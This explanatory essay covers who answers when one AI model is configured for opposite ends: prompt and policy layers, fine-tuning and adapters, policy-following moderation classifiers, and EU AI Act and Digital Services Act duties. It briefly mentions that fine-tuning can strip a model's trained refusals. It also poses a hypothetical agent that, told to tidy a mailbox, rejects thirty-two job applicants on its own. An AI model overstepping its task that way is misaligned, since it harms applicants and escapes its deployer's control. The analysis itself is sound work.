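# Who is responsible when one AI model is configured to follow opposite rules

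## How one set of weights can follow opposite rules

A trained AI language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer sets the weights by training the model on a very large body of examples. What a working system does also depends on the instructions, filters, permissions and contracts that the organisation using the model puts around it. By changing these, an organisation can use the same file for purposes that its other users would reject. Several parties might be responsible for the result: the organisation that trained the model, anyone who retrained it, the company whose computers run it, and the organisation that put it to use.

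In a hypothetical case, a country's culture ministry and a newspaper run by exiles from that country download the same open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. Each computes a checksum, a short string derived from every byte of the file, and gets the one the developer published, so the two copies are identical. The ministry sets up its copy to screen social media posts about a forbidden dock strike and recommend their deletion. The newspaper sets up its copy to find the same posts, translate them and draft reports. When asked whether the strike took place, the ministry's system refuses to answer, while the newspaper's gives dates and the names of ports.

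### The layers around the file

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses its weights and the context, which is all the text it has at that moment, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The same weights therefore give different probabilities when the context changes. Configuration means everything that steers a model without changing its weight file. It works on the context or on what happens before and after the model runs. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) points out that weights are useful only with metadata, conversion scripts and the software that loads and runs them.

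The first layer is the system prompt, standing instructions that the model reads before each user's message. The ministry's prompt might open by describing the model as an assistant to the state censor, and the newspaper's might describe it as a researcher for a free press. One such sentence can greatly change a model's answers. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and scored models' answers from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). They also tested the models with two one-sentence system prompts, one casting the model as a staunch defender of individual rights and the other as a staunch defender of "government authority and social control". In English, the average gap between scores under the two prompts was 3.10 points out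 of a possible 4. Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 with no system prompt, among the lowest scores, but came close to 5 under the pro-government prompt. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under that prompt.

Newer models behave similarly. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, dilemmas in which two values conflict, and asked each model to argue for one side, the other, or neither. In 93 of 100 pairings of model and value, the answers shifted in the requested direction whichever side the model was asked to argue. But none of the ten models turned against independent thought or concern for all people on average, even when the prompt invited criticism of those values, so what a deployer can obtain by prompting depends partly on what the developer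 trained into the weights. Both experiments used an AI model to grade the answers, and both measured opinions about invented dilemmas rather than conduct in a real job. Small differences in the results therefore mean little, but a shift of three points on a five-point scale is substantial.

A hosted model, which customers reach over the internet while the developer keeps the model file, receives other instructions besides the deployer's system prompt. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" that ranks the developer's baseline rules first, the instructions of the company building the application second, and the user's requests last. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. It learns this ranking largely through training, so it tends to follow the ranking but may not always do so. The paper's review of 287 papers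 found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions can achieve. Companies can rewrite a system prompt very quickly, and most keep theirs confidential.

Policy text is the next layer. A system prompt may be a single sentence, whereas a policy is a rule book with definitions, exceptions and worked examples, which the deployer places in the model's context or gives to a separate checking model. Policy text is usually how an institution's doctrine, the rules by which it decides what it permits, enters the system. Examples of doctrine include an army's rules on the use of force, a state's list of forbidden subjects, a platform's content standards and the rulings of a religious body. Because doctrine exists before and apart from any AI system, somebody has to translate it into text that a model can apply, and the translation can be wrong even where the doctrine is clear.

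An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's reply before the user sees it. Either can block, replace or record the text it checks. The ministry might use an output filter to block every reply that names the dockers' union, whatever else the reply said. Many filters are small AI models with their own weights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the model more broadly as one component among many, each with its own provider, version and failures, and notes that a change to any component changes how the whole system behaves.

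Tools and permissions determine what the output can do. A tool is a connection through which the system searches a database, sends a message or deletes a file. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, gives the example of a system that proposes deleting an article. The publishing software around the model determines whether the deletion can go ahead, whether anyone can reverse it and whether a log records it. The ministry could allow its system to remove posts, or only to list them, without changing the prompt.

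*Open vs. Closed Weights* (EHO Musings, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that a tendency to compromise computer infrastructure "can drop over 100x" under ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. This suggests that these outer layers can together have a large effect on behaviour. The word "can" probably means that 100x is a favourable case, and the figure does not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the software.

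A human approval step requires a person to approve the system's proposed action before it is carried out. For example, an official at the ministry might have to confirm each deletion. That official formally makes the decision, but Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a clear risk that people in this position stop exercising judgment and approve whatever the system suggests. If one official has to review ten thousand posts a day, the approval step may change very little.

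Licences and contracts come last. Unlike the rest, they change what a deployer is allowed to do but not how the model behaves. If the model's licence forbids censorship, the ministry is in breach from the first day, but its system still works. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed in its 2024 report on open weights that such limits are hard to enforce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a usage policy "a document, not a control" once weights are public. A contract for a hosted model is easier to enforce because the developer can cut off a customer who breaks it.

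### Fine-tuning and the adapter

Fine-tuning changes θ itself. The fine-tuner gives the model more examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, repeats this many times and saves the result as a new file with a new checksum. This usually costs a small fraction of what the original training did. It also requires no contact with the developer. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) note in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a fine-tuner need not know how the original model was built, and its builders need not know what the fine-tuner intends.

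Changes made by fine-tuning are copied with the model file, while a system prompt is not. If the newspaper gives a colleague a copy of its downloaded model, the colleague gets the developer's model without the newspaper's prompt. If the ministry fine-tunes its copy to deny that the strike happened, every copy of the new file will keep that denial, and deleting the prompt will not remove it. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals that the developer trained in, but it does not affect controls outside the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems while they run, found that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model while those on the surrounding platform can persist.

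An adapter resembles configuration but belongs with fine-tuning, because somebody has to train it and it changes the numbers the model computes with. It is a small file that the software loads beside the weights. To see how the most common kind works, suppose one table of weights, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The fine-tuner leaves W alone and trains two thin tables, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), which together hold 65,536 numbers. When the model runs, the software computes with W + BA in place of W. The fine-tuner can even add BA to W permanently and save the sum as a new weight file that behaves in essentially the same way. An adapter resembles configuration because removing it restores the original model and the original file keeps its checksum, so a legal test based only on that checksum would miss the adapter.

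### Who can see, change and stop what

Five kinds of actor come up repeatedly. The developer trains the original model, and a fine-tuner retrains it. A hosting service runs the model on its computers for others or, like the repository Hugging Face, stores the file for download. The deployer configures the model and puts it to use, and the user types the requests. One organisation can hold several of these roles. For example, a developer that offers its own chatbot is also the host and deployer.

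| Actor | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sees whatever traffic it logs; can change weights, baseline rules and filters; can suspend a customer or withdraw the model | Sees nothing of use on other people's machines; can publish a new version but cannot alter or recall existing copies |
| Fine-tuner | Works through the developer's interface, if there is one, and never holds the file; loses the model if the developer ends access | Holds the whole file and can change any weight; cannot recall its own version once others have copied it |
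| Hosting service | Often the developer itself; a separate cloud company may log requests, add filters and close accounts | Has similar powers over models on its own computers; a repository can remove a file from its site but not from users' disks |
| Deployer | Sees its own prompts and, usually, its users' conversations; can change prompts, filters, tools and approval steps but not the weights; can shut its own service | Has the same powers, and also chooses the version, can alter the weights and keeps the logs if it runs the model itself |
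| User | Sees the replies and rarely the instructions behind them; can change its own requests and stop using the service | Has the same limits, unless the user runs the file personally and so gains the deployer's powers |

The columns differ most on whether the developer can stop the model being used. The seller of a closed model can modify or withdraw it unilaterally, which *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats as a supply risk for governments that depend on it. An open-weight developer gives up that power. The NTIA cites the French company Mistral, which released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Outside controls also work best on deployers who cooperate with them. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state acting as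 deployer, a category that might well include the invented ministry.

Knowledge is spread as unevenly as control. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how others will use the models, while users know their own purposes but may never learn of the weaknesses. They also add the recipient to the chain, someone who is affected by a system but has no part in producing it. In the invented case, the recipient is the docker whose post disappears.

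### Three meanings of responsibility

The docker might mean any of three things by saying that somebody is responsible. The first is that somebody breached a duty owed to a regulator, which can happen before any harm occurs and can lead to a fine or an order to withdraw a product. The second is that somebody is liable, meaning legally obliged to compensate the person harmed. More than one party may be liable for the same harm, and theories of who should pay differ widely. The third is that somebody deserves moral or political blame, which can fall on a company that broke no rule.

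Regulatory duties in the European Union depend largely on how the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines "provider" and "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives both definitions. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A deployer that changes a system's purpose can become a provider. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, did not change either definition. Academic usage varies. Reed and colleagues, for example, call the firm that adapts a model for a particular use the "deployer", and the Act's deployer the "user".

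A Dutch case from before today's chatbots shows two meanings of responsibility, regulatory and political, applied to the same facts. The tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that it had broken no duty, because no human had personally decided to discriminate and the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument, holding that an organisation takes on regulatory responsibility when it deploys a decision-making system and uses its output. A parliamentary inquiry reached a political judgment in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. Neither the ruling nor the report itself awarded compensation to the people the system had marked.

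## A moderation model that applies whatever policy it is given

The Dutch tax authority blamed a model that it poorly understood. An excuse like that is easier to check when the rules are in a separate text that anyone can read and replace. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models that work this way, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Both are classifiers, models that sort content into categories such as permitted and forbidden, and whoever runs them defines the categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to screen out fake reviews.

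### From policy to verdict

The deployer's software puts the written policy and one item of content, such as a post or a whole conversation, in the model's context. The model writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning that compares the item with the policy, and then a verdict. The policy affects the reasoning, and both affect the verdict. Other software reads the verdict and deletes the item, passes it to a person or does nothing. OpenAI leaves that choice, like the choice of policy, to "the developer", meaning whoever builds the application.

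A traditional classifier does not take a policy as input. People label thousands of examples under a fixed policy, and training adjusts the classifier's weights until it reproduces the labels. Because the classifier learns the policy only through these examples, a new policy requires new training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer can change the policy by editing its text, but the model's general ability to apply a policy still comes from training. OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

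Suppose the culture ministry and the exiles' newspaper each download gpt-oss-safeguard, the ministry to screen social media and the newspaper to moderate its readers' forum. The ministry's policy forbids reports of unauthorised work stoppages and lists the dock strike as an example. The newspaper's policy permits first-hand accounts of labour disputes and forbids posts that deny a strike its reporters have confirmed. A dockworker writes, "Day four at the north port. No ship has been unloaded since Monday, and we are staying out." The model should label this post a violation under the ministry's policy, because it reports a listed stoppage, and permitted under the newspaper's, because it is a first-hand account. A second post, claiming that the port is only closed for repairs, should get the opposite labels. All four labels would be correct by the standard OpenAI trained the model to meet,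 which is agreement with the policy supplied.

Models do not always apply the policy they are given. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image classifiers on pictures that one policy permits and another forbids, such as nudity that is acceptable under a context-sensitive policy but not under a family-safe one. The existing models it used for comparison often relied on a generic idea of unsafe content and missed the difference between policies.

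### How accurately the model applies a policy

OpenAI's main test gave the model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under every policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports scores of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking 43.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI fine-tuned the larger classifier, 32.5%. The scores look low partly because of this scoring rule. If each item came with five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score about 47%. OpenAI does not give the number of policies per item, so outsiders cannot calculate a model's accuracy on a single policy from its score.

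OpenAI reported F1 scores on two public data sets. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that deserved flagging) with recall (the share of items deserving flagging that the model flagged). The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 82.9% on OpenAI's own 2022 moderation set and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of users' messages to a chatbot, where gpt-5-thinking did slightly better. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every post is also slow and expensive. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines, so Safety Reasoner never checks the rest against the written policy.

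An outside test, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), found a more specific weakness. It pairs each of 1,000 AI-generated conversations with three policies and tests whether models can identify every rule that a conversation breaks. The simplest policies average 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the average to 29. The hardest restates the rules in a fictional framework whose concepts the model must learn from the policy itself. The table gives the share of conversations for which a model identified exactly the rules that were broken.

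| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Fictional framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

In the middle column, OpenAI's classifier goes from 2.0% to 42.3% with no change to its weights. The rise comes from having it judge one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered alongside that rule. Two deployers with the same weights and the same policy could therefore get very different results, depending on how they feed in the rules. The better method costs more to run, and someone has to work out beforehand which rules affect one another. AI models voted on the correct answers in this test,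 and human experts agreed with them on more than 90% of a checked sample, so errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain a score of 2%.

Other organisations have since released classifiers that read policies. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one that accepts a free-form policy or a custom list of categories, and uses a default list if it receives neither. This default matters for responsibility, because a deployer that supplies neither enforces the developer's policy. In one set of custom-policy tests, the classifier's F1 ranged from 0.72 for a game scenario to 1.00 for a language-learning one. Turning on reasoning raised the game score to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film scenario from 0.86 to 0.73.

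### The swap test

A verdict y depends on the model's weights θ, the policy and other configuration p, and the content x, or y = f(θ, p, x). An investigator can test the effect of the configuration by changing the policy in p while keeping θ and x fixed. If the verdict changes as the new policy requires, the policy made the difference. The investigator can test the effect of the weights by running another model with the same p and x. Each comparison needs repeated runs because a model that picks its tokens partly at random can give different verdicts on identical input. Anyone can run both comparisons on open-weight models. Outsiders usually depend on the company for access to a hosted model, as they did when xAI blamed a changed prompt for the output of its chatbot Grok.

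Deleting one rule from a policy can reveal more about a model than reversing the whole policy. *LPG* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule and asked for a new verdict, which should then have been "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier built to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. If the verdict is still "unsafe" after the deletion, it comes from the weights or from a misreading of one of the remaining rules. Censorship trained into the weights, as in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, could produce the same result. The experiment did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, so its rate is unknown.

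*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several models applied the same 177 rules, based on the policy of the social network Bluesky. The researchers labelled 4,000 posts by hand. On 1,000 posts drawn at random, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60, the open-weight Gemma 4 0.52 and GPT-5.6 0.41. Only about 27 of those posts broke the rules, so a few different verdicts could change the ranking. The gap was larger between the general model Llama 4 and Llama Guard 4, which Meta fine-tuned on a fixed list of harms. With Bluesky's policy in context, Llama 4 scored 0.44 and Llama Guard 0.24. Llama Guard scored 0.14 with its own list. Fine-tuning on one set of rules seems to have made Llama Guard worse at following another.

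Majumdar and colleagues also examined posts on which Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 disagreed. When Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it. Across all the disagreements, two of the researchers often differed over which model's decision was better, with an agreement score of 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The preference was clearer when Gemma labelled adult content as sexual and Qwen labelled it as pornography; the researchers preferred Gemma's decision in 89% of those cases.

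These comparisons let an investigator separate two complaints that look the same to the docker whose post was deleted. If the ministry's system deleted it, people who read the ministry's policy will agree that it forbids the post, even if they object to the policy. Other capable models will probably reach the same verdict, and removing the strike rule should reverse it. In this case the model has faithfully applied a bad policy, and the policy's author is at fault. If the newspaper's system deleted the same post, readers of its policy will agree that the post is allowed, and the model has misapplied a good policy. The model's weights may not be the only cause, so the investigator should also test the model with the relevant rule alone. If it then reaches the correct verdict, the way the deployer presented the policy probably contributed to the error. If careful human readers also disagree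 about the post, the author has probably left the rule unclear.

The model's own explanation is weaker evidence than the result of swapping the policy. OpenAI warns that the model's chain of thought can contain invented material, including wording that does not reflect the policy it was asked to interpret.

### How far a prompt can move a model's politics

A deployer that writes a neutral policy may still get partisan verdicts if the model's weights lean one way, and may try to correct the lean with a prompt. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works by putting 70 political statements to seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered all the statements ten times with no persona and ten times under each of 12 political personas, ranging from moderate to extreme, written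 into the system prompt.

The prompt accounted for about 88% of the variation in the models' economic positions and 93% in their social positions. Average differences between models accounted for less than 3%, and differences in how models reacted to the same persona accounted for a further 8% and 5%, respectively. These shares depend heavily on the design, since the researchers deliberately chose personas far apart. An audit by Sakhawat and colleagues, which Bućan's team cites, kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questions, and the choice of model then explained over 90% of the variation. There is therefore no general figure for how much of a model's politics comes from its prompt. The swap test works for a particular verdict because it specifies which two policies or models are being compared.

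Some bias remained under prompting. Without a persona, all seven models started on the progressive side of the social scale, and six also started on the economic left. Prompts could move the models far towards authority or free markets, but the models rarely combined left-wing economics with traditional social views, even when instructed to. Bućan and colleagues regard such gaps as more serious than a biased starting point, because a deployer can shift the starting point with a prompt but has to change the model itself to close a gap. The models had to choose one of five fixed answers, which may exaggerate their shifts.

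Answering questionnaires is also quite different from moderating content. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave six models politically extreme personas and asked them to identify harmful content. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the persona's ideology affected how readily a model labelled content harmful, and on a political task the models tended to defend their persona's side. A platform that monitors only overall accuracy could miss such a shift. The effect may often be small. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found that personas mattered less in detecting hate speech than the size of the model and the group under attack.

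### Who answers for a verdict

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and deploy the models. The licence provides them "as is" and disclaims liability for damage as far as the law allows. OpenAI also attaches its gpt-oss usage policy, a short request that users comply with applicable law. Neither document forbids political censorship, so the ministry breaches neither if its country's law permits the deletions. According to OpenAI's help pages, the models run on infrastructure the user controls, not through OpenAI's services. OpenAI therefore cannot see or stop what a deployer does with them.

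OpenAI bears somewhat more responsibility when it writes the policy itself. In March 2026 it published ready-made rules for protecting teenagers, formatted as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). A badly drafted rule in that set would be OpenAI's mistake, although a platform would still have chosen to enforce it.

In the EU, the platform owes the main duties to a person whose post is removed. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, places its moderation duties on the services that carry users' content, not on the suppliers of their classifiers. Article 14 requires a service to explain its moderation rules and tools, including automated ones, and to enforce its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. A platform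 therefore cannot fully defend a removal by showing that the model followed its policy, because it must also answer for how the policy restricts speech.

Under Article 17, the platform must give the affected user specific reasons for a removal and disclose any use of automated means in the decision. Copying the model's chain of thought into that notice would be risky, since the reasoning may misstate the rule. Article 20 requires all but small platforms to let users complain, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, which can't be made by automated means alone. Article 15 requires regular reports, except from small firms, with indicators of the automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. OpenAI's 46.3% would be a poor substitute for a platform's own measurement, because OpenAI obtained it with different policies and content.

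These duties apply whether the policy or the weights caused a wrongful deletion. A platform that traced the error to the weights could probably claim little from OpenAI under the licence, because it accepted a free model along with its disclaimer and published limitations.

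## A general model turned into a hiring tool under the EU AI Act

Unlike the Digital Services Act, the AI Act can move the main duties from one firm to another. It gives most of them to a system's provider, and a deployer can become the provider by putting a general system to a new use, even if it doesn't change the model's weights.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through such a case for CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation. A developer offers a general chat system built on a large language model and does not sell it as high-risk, the Act's category for uses that are lawful only under strict conditions. Another company licenses the system to build a recruiting tool. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt template, and gets back a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Schnurr concludes that Article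 25(1)(c) makes the second company the provider of a high-risk system, because that company has changed what the system is for.

### From a prompt template to a change of role

Whether a system is high-risk depends first on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in instructions, advertising, other statements and technical documents. If all the developer's documents describe a writing and research assistant and clearly rule out hiring, the general system is not high-risk.

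The company's template narrows the system's purpose to ranking job applicants. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, in eight areas such as education, law enforcement and employment. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples for each area. One example, software that compares CVs with a job description and produces scores or a "top 5", is almost exactly the company's tool.

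The company's ranking tool does not fit the exemptions in Article 6(3). They cover systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment, and a ranking is itself an assessment. The exemptions also exclude any system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate such things as their performance at work, and scoring CVs almost certainly does that.

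Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category either, because the European Commission regards human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. In the draft's example, recruiters can override the ranking, but the system is still high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decision.

Article 25(1)(c) then applies. The official text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, covers anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system already on the market so that it becomes high-risk when it was not classified as high-risk before. The provision expressly includes general-purpose systems and does not require a technical change. Under Article 25(2), the developer stops being the provider "of that specific AI system" but remains the provider of the general system that its other customers use. Retraining a model can affect a company's legal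 role less than a prompt does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases, depending mainly on how much computing power it used.

In the notation used above for moderation models, the company changed the configuration p but not the weights θ. The draft guidelines contain an even closer comparison. A job seeker's tool compares a CV with an advertised position and suggests changes to improve the candidate's chances, while an employer's tool scores how well the same CV matches the same position. Both tools could send the same two documents to the same model. The employer's tool is high-risk, but the job seeker's tool is outside point 4(a) because the candidate controls it and only the candidate sees the results.

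### The new provider's duties and their dates

The company must ensure its tool meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. activeMind.legal's *Article 16* lists further duties. The company needs a quality management system, must keep any logs it controls and must register the tool. Before the tool goes into service, it must undergo a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the requirements. The company must also draw up an EU declaration of conformity and put the CE marking on the tool or its documents. These duties apply even if the company builds the tool only for its own recruiters, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes own use.

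A company that only rents access to the model can, on its own, document its prompt template, keep its logs and test whether men and women with equivalent CVs get different rankings. But it did not train the model and cannot inspect the weights, so it depends on the developer for facts about the training data and the model's known failures.

No company has these duties yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Under the Act, a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply, but by October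 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

The guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission published draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. It has also promised guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, the test for changes to systems that are already high-risk. As of early December 2026, none of the three seems to have been published. The draft is not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

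### When recruiters use a general assistant

In Schnurr's next version of the case, the company licenses the chat system as an assistant for all its employees. Its HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it for systematic comparisons between candidates. Schnurr finds it much less clear that this makes the company a provider. The draft guidelines are clearer about some of these requests than others.

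| What a recruiter asks for | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A table of the degrees and dates in each CV | Exempt, because the system organises facts without judging them |
| A five-line summary of each CV | Uncertain, because the choice of what to leave out can affect who gets an interview |
| A comparison of each candidate with the job description | Probably high-risk, because the system assesses how well people fit the criteria |
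| A list of whom to interview | High-risk, because the system selects candidates |

CV summaries are the hardest use to classify as high-risk or not. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the main test for HR tools is whether the system materially influences a decision about a person. A system is more likely to do so if it produces a separate output for each individual and operates within the same process as the decision. A tool that summarizes CVs for a recruiter does both. If the summary omits a qualification and the recruiter reads nothing else, the candidate may lose an interview because of the model.

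Unlike the table, which classifies requests, the Act classifies systems by a purpose that the provider sets in advance. One recruiter's question probably does not modify the intended purpose of a company-wide assistant. On a narrow reading, the employer would have to adopt the new purpose, for example by writing a template or telling its recruiters to use the assistant for comparisons. This reading fits the definition of intended purpose, which relies on what the provider has stated. But an employer could also benefit from it by letting staff compare candidates every day and deliberately putting nothing in writing. DLA Piper thinks that the draft's test depends more on how a tool affects people in practice than on its stated purpose, which would make that tactic risky.

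### Changed settings in a system that is already high-risk

A customer who substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk becomes its provider under Article 25(1)(b). Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that was assessed.

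Schnurr's example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are likely to count as a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment did not anticipate them. In a more difficult variant, the retailer adds no data or features. It uses the vendor's own settings page to lower the shortlist cut-off and change the "scoring weights", which set how much each criterion counts and are unrelated to the model's weights.

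Suppose the system scores unbroken work history and a skills test out of 10, weights them at 30% and 70%, and shortlists anyone whose weighted score is at least 7. A candidate with 9 for work history and 6 for skills gets 6.9 and misses the shortlist. A candidate returning from parental leave, with 4 and 9, gets 7.5 and makes it. If the retailer changes the weights to 60% and 40%, the first candidate gets 7.8 and is shortlisted, while the second gets 6.0 and is not. The system now puts people with career breaks at a disadvantage, although nobody has changed its code or training data.

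Whether the retailer is legally a deployer or the provider depends largely on what the vendor assessed at the start. If the vendor tested the full range of settings it offers, it foresaw the retailer's change, and the retailer is still a deployer. If it tested only the default settings, the retailer may have become the provider. Schnurr points out that vendors can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, because its scope determines who has to pay for later ones. A vendor could advertise a very flexible product and assess only a small part of what the settings allow.

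Changing a model's weights is not necessarily a substantial modification either. Schnurr also considers a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer version, and an HR department that regularly retrains its system on the last twelve months of applications. Both changes might count as routine if the original assessment planned for them. But many routine updates could add up to a very different system, so Schnurr suggests that regulators consider periodically checking their combined effect.

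### An agent that starts rejecting applicants

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks using other software. Suppose an office manager asks one to clear the backlog in a shared mailbox, which happens to contain forty job applications. The agent reads them, invites eight people to interviews and rejects the other thirty-two. Schnurr describes the general problem, in which a developer adds planning and tool use to its chat system and the system then takes on high-risk tasks that nobody deployed it to do.

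Article 25(1)(c) applies only if someone has modified the system's intended purpose. Here the developer sold a general agent, the employer connected it to the mailbox, and the manager wanted the inbox tidied. Schnurr thinks the provision is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour, and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the employer.

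Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, linked AI systems, including agents, would be assessed as a single system if their joint output influences a decision about a person. This would stop a provider from splitting a hiring tool into several harmless-looking parts. But the rule applies only if the parts together serve an intended high-risk purpose, and nobody intended the agent to select job applicants. The employer is probably the easiest party to blame, since it gave the agent access to the mailbox and could have required approval before any email went out. Article 25(1)(c), however, depends on the system's intended purpose, not on who controlled it.

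### One emotion model in a call centre

A change of purpose can make a lawful emotion recognition system illegal. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the ban took effect in February 2025, so it already applies, unlike the high-risk duties. Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally high-risk under Annex III. The Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, so the definition doesn't cover an assistant that guesses someone's mood from the wording of an email.

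A call centre might use software that analyses a customer's tone, pitch and volume, and transfers angry callers to a human agent. The draft guidelines list this use as high-risk, so it is lawful if the provider and deployer meet their duties. If a manager switches the same model to the employees' audio channel to check whether they sound cheerful enough, it infers emotions at work, which the Act bans. The ban's safety exception would probably allow a third use, in which the model warns that a crane operator is panicking so that a supervisor can halt the lift. That system would still be high-risk. A system that detects drowsy drivers does not count as emotion recognition, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state.

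The European Commission holds that if a system falls under both the ban on emotion recognition at work and the high-risk rules, the ban prevails, whatever precautions the provider or deployer has taken. The ban covers sale as well as use, so a firm that markets software for monitoring employees' moods breaks it, as does the employer that buys the software. A firm that sells software only for analysing customers is in a better position if an employer misuses it. The video feature that Schnurr's retailer added could also fall under the ban if it judged candidates' emotions from their faces and the authorities treated a job interview as part of the workplace.

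### What the developer still owes

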